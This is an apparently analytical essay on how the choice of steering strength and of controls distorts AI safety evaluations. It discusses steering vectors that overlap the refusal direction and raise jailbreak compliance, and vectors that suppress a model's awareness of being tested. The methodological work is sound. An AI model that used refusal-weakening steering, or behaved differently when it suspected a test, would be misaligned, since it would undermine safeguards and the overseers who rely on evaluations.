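Steering can change a model's safety unintentionally. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models toward traits such as openness and self-awareness, then measured how often the models complied with harmful requests, with and without jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals). Depending on the trait, steering raised compliance by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50.

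Overlap with the refusal direction, a direction in activation space that controls whether a model refuses, explained much of this. In one jailbreak setting, it explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models. Vectors increased compliance when they pointed away from refusal and reduced it when they pointed toward refusal.

This suggests another explanation for Anthropic's result. The Testing vs. Conversation vector may happen to weaken refusal, which would make the model cooperate more with misuse and harmful system prompts. Comparison with the train vectors cannot rule this out, because those vectors may not overlap with the refusal direction at all. A better control would be a vector that overlaps with the refusal direction to a similar degree but has no connection with testing. If steering with it increased misuse equally, awareness would not be needed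 to explain the increase.

The study tested strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5, but its summary of changes in compliance uses only 1.5, and its measure of each vector's overall effect uses only −1.5 and 1.5. If compliance peaks at a strength of 1 and then falls as the text degrades, both summaries understate the risk. The judge labeled incomprehensible answers separately, so broken text counted as neither compliance nor safe behavior. Li and colleagues also found larger changes in larger Qwen models, but they used the same multipliers for every model. The same multiplier may be a stronger dose in one model than in another, which could contribute to the difference.

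Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, learned a direction to remove from a steering vector so that the vector keeps its intended effect without weakening refusal. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering raised the average success rate of jailbreaks from 24.5% to 35.0%. Removing the standard refusal direction from the vector lowered the rate only to 33.6%, while removing the learned direction lowered it to 15.7%, below the unsteered rate.

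Removing part of a vector also shortens it, so a weaker dose could account for some of an improvement like this. The general formula in the paper rescales the cleaned vector to its original length, but the simplified version used in the main experiments omits that step. Li and Kasneci partly address the problem by requiring the cleaned vector to produce nearly the same word probabilities as the original on prompts about the intended behavior. It would also help to compare the cleaned vector with the original at a lower α, chosen so that both have the same intended effect. If the original vector caused as few jailbreaks at that strength, cleaning it would have no advantage over lowering α.

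### Biases and remedies

These studies suggest seven ways in which the choice of strength, or the way of measuring its effects, can distort a safety result.

| Practice | Likely error | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Reading one strength | Effect too small if the dose is too low or breaks the text | Test strengths on both sides and report incoherence at each |
| Keeping only coherent outputs | Rate usually too high | Also report the share of all outputs |
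| Tuning and testing on the same prompts | Effect too large | Report results on new prompts |
| Choosing the strength with the largest effect | Effect too large | Choose by coherence, or measure the winner again |
| Tuning the real vector but not the random control | Gap between them too large | Give both the same search |
| Matching the control only by size | Gap usually too large | Also match it by incoherence |
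| Measuring damage by multiple choice | Damage too small, so the chosen dose is too high | Judge free text of realistic length |

Exaggerating the effect of steering causes a false alarm when the experiment is meant to reveal hidden misbehavior, but makes a weak safeguard look strong when steering is meant to suppress misbehavior, as in the negative steering by Wang and colleagues. An underdose has the opposite effects, so neither error is always safe.

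Keeping only coherent outputs can also lower the measured rate of the target behavior. When the response to steering is bimodal, the coherent answers may be the ones that steering barely affected. If 80% of answers are derailed and the remaining 20% are almost unsteered, the coherent answers show little of the target behavior however strong the vector is. Dropping broken answers changes the mix of prompts too, because prompts whose answers break easily disappear from the sample. Resampling each prompt until it gives a coherent answer keeps the mix but hides how often answers broke.

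Multiple-choice tests miss damage because the answer can be a single token. Suppose steering gives every token a 0.5% chance of derailing the text. A one-token answer then breaks 0.5% of the time, while a 200-token answer breaks 63% of the time (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). Under a limit of 10% broken answers, this dose would pass a test with one-token answers but fail one with 200-token answers. An agent that writes thousands of tokens before finishing a task would almost always fail. Test outputs should therefore be as long as those in the safety evaluation.

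The intended effect can also depend on the answer format. Li and Kasneci scored it in free text instead of multiple choice because free text is closer to how people use models. They also studied only the three most steerable behaviors. This makes it easier to see whether cleaning a vector preserves its effect, but it doesn't show how much harm less effective vectors cause at the higher strengths they might need.

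### What a control should match

Steering with a random vector as a control shows how much of an effect comes simply from disturbing the model. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* cites earlier work in which random vectors weakened refusal, so the disturbance alone can make a model less safe.

The simplest control is a random vector of the same size as the steering vector, but it may disturb the model much less. Qwen3.5-27B's activations have 5,120 dimensions, so a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.014 (1 ÷ √5,120) with any given direction. At a relative strength of 0.3, a random vector therefore shifts the activation along the refusal direction by only about 0.4% of the activation's length. A control made from real text, like Anthropic's train sentences, is more likely to point along directions that the model uses.

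Matching by incoherence instead shows whether the vector causes more harm than other steering that damages the text equally. In the invented example below, any harmful answer counts if it is still coherent.

| Vector | Relative strength | Harmful | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | 0.3 | 50% | 10% |
| Random direction, matched by size | 0.3 | 3% | 1% |
| Random direction, matched by incoherence | 0.8 | 22% | 10% |

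The harm attributed to the vector's particular direction is 47 points when the random direction is matched by size, and 28 points when it is matched by incoherence. Both figures are correct, because the first compares equal additions to the activation and the second compares equal damage to the text. If the random direction had reached 50% harm at a strength of 0.8, the size-matched gap would still be 47 points, even though any steering that made 10% of outputs incoherent would have done as much harm. A study that claims to have found a direction for misalignment should report both comparisons.

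In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, the control vector came from a model fine-tuned on secure code. At α = 3 it caused no misaligned answers, and all 313 answers to the harmful requests were coherent. The paper used the same α for both vectors and did not rescale them to the same length, so the control may have been a weaker dose. Another reason to suspect this is that the model fine-tuned on secure code gave misaligned answers to 9.9% of the requests, but its vector reproduced none of that misalignment. Raising the control's strength until its outputs started to break would show whether it is harmless or only weak.

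The number of random control directions also matters. A steering vector that is no different from a random one would still have the largest effect one time in six when tested against five random directions. Using nineteen would reduce that chance to 5%. Confidence intervals for each vector can't replace the extra directions, because averaging over more conversations doesn't measure how much random directions differ from one another.

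A control also needs the same search over strengths as the real vector. Otherwise, picking the best strength inflates the real vector's result but not the control's.

### Two models, two rules and opposite conclusions

Even without noise or a poor control, two sensible rules for choosing the steering strength can disagree about which model is safer. Here, model A has the dose curve from the first section's invented example, but the target behavior is now a harmful answer. Model B needs stronger steering but then gives more harmful answers.

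| Model | Relative strength | Unaffected | Harmful | Incoherent | Harmful among coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 40% | 50% | 10% | 56% |
| A | 0.4 | 15% | 55% | 30% | 79% |
| B | 0.3 | 72% | 25% | 3% | 26% |
| B | 0.4 | 30% | 60% | 10% | 67% |

One evaluator steers both models at a shared strength of 0.3. Model B looks clearly safer, with 25% harmful answers compared with 50% for model A. Another evaluator steers each model at the highest strength that keeps incoherence at or below 10%, which is 0.3 for A and 0.4 for B. Model B now looks more dangerous, with 60% harmful answers compared with 50% for A.

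With 200 outputs per condition, the 25-point gap is more than five standard errors and the 10-point gap is about two. More data would make both evaluators more certain of their opposite conclusions.

The choice of denominator can also reverse the ranking. At a shared strength of 0.4, B has the worse rate among all answers (60%, compared with 55% for A), but A has the worse rate among coherent answers (79%, compared with 67% for B).

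The right rule for choosing the strength depends on the threat. If a company plans to deploy both models with the same vector at the same relative strength, results at the shared dose show what its users will see. If the concern is an attacker who can adjust the strength, each model's own limit is more relevant, because the attacker will raise the strength until the vector works. An attacker who can discard incoherent answers cares about the share of coherent ones, and may accept far more than 10% incoherence.

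If steering is meant to suppress awareness of testing, the two strengths should leave both models with equally little awareness, because the evaluator wants to know how the models behave when they do not suspect a test. Neither rule quite achieves this. The evaluator has to measure awareness separately, as Anthropic did with the activation oracle, and choose the strengths before looking at the safety results.

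### The case for one shared strength

A shared strength is simple to report and repeat, and it leaves developers little room to bias the result, deliberately or not. The strength has to be fixed before anyone sees the results, preferably by an outside evaluator. A developer who wants a model to look safe then cannot stop the search early, choose a strict coherence judge to keep the dose low, or report whichever strength gives the lowest rate of harm.

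Using the same strength for every vector also meant that Anthropic could compare four awareness vectors and several controls, all at a strength of 0.1, without wondering whether one had benefited from more tuning.

When all vectors share one strength, the most fragile vector limits how strongly the others can be applied. Suppose four vectors start to make the text incoherent at strengths of 0.1, 0.15, 0.2 and 0.3. A shared strength that keeps the text coherent for all of them can be no higher than 0.1, which is the most the first vector tolerates but only a third of what the last one does. A vector that appears to have no effect may therefore just need a higher strength. In the resistance study by McKenzie and colleagues, the best shared strength likewise produced far fewer self-corrections than strengths set for each feature.

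Anthropic's ranking of vectors could partly reflect this problem. Its Testing vs. Conversation vector, built from a single pair of prompts, had the largest effect, while the vector that averaged many prompts had little. Donnelly and colleagues tested the same pair and an average of 16 pairs from the study that supplied Anthropic's prompts, giving each vector its own layers and strength. The average worked better, reducing the marker rate from 98.2% to 76.0%, compared with 84.0% for the single pair. The models, layers and outcomes differed, so this does not show that Anthropic used too low a strength for its averaged vector. Running that vector at its own coherence limit would test this explanation.

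### The case for calibrating each vector

Calibrating the strength for each vector gives each one a fair chance to work and makes a negative result more informative. The evaluator can say that the vector had no effect even at the highest strength that left the text readable, whereas with an arbitrary shared strength, the dose may just have been too low.

Calibration takes little computation compared with a large safety evaluation. Calibrating four vectors and five controls with 100 short outputs each takes 900 outputs. In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic averaged its audit scores over about 2,400 investigations per model, and a single investigation takes much more computation than a short reply.

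Calibration's weakness is that it adds many choices: the judge, the incoherence limit, the calibration prompts, the range of strengths and the stopping rule. Each can change the dose, so an evaluator could try several combinations and publish the one with the most convenient result. Even an honest evaluator should retest the chosen dose for coherence on new prompts, since it may have passed the first time by luck.

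Fixing the procedure in advance, instead of the strength, keeps most of the benefits of both approaches. The evaluator would publish the judge, limit, prompts and search rule before starting, then choose each strength by coherence alone, without using the safety questions in the search. The controls would go through the same procedure. Chat and agent evaluations would need separate searches because the dose curve can shift between them.

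Also running every vector at one shared strength would reveal cases like models A and B. The report would then show that B gives fewer harmful answers than A under weak steering (25% versus 50% at a strength of 0.3) but more when each model is steered at its own limit (60% versus 50%).
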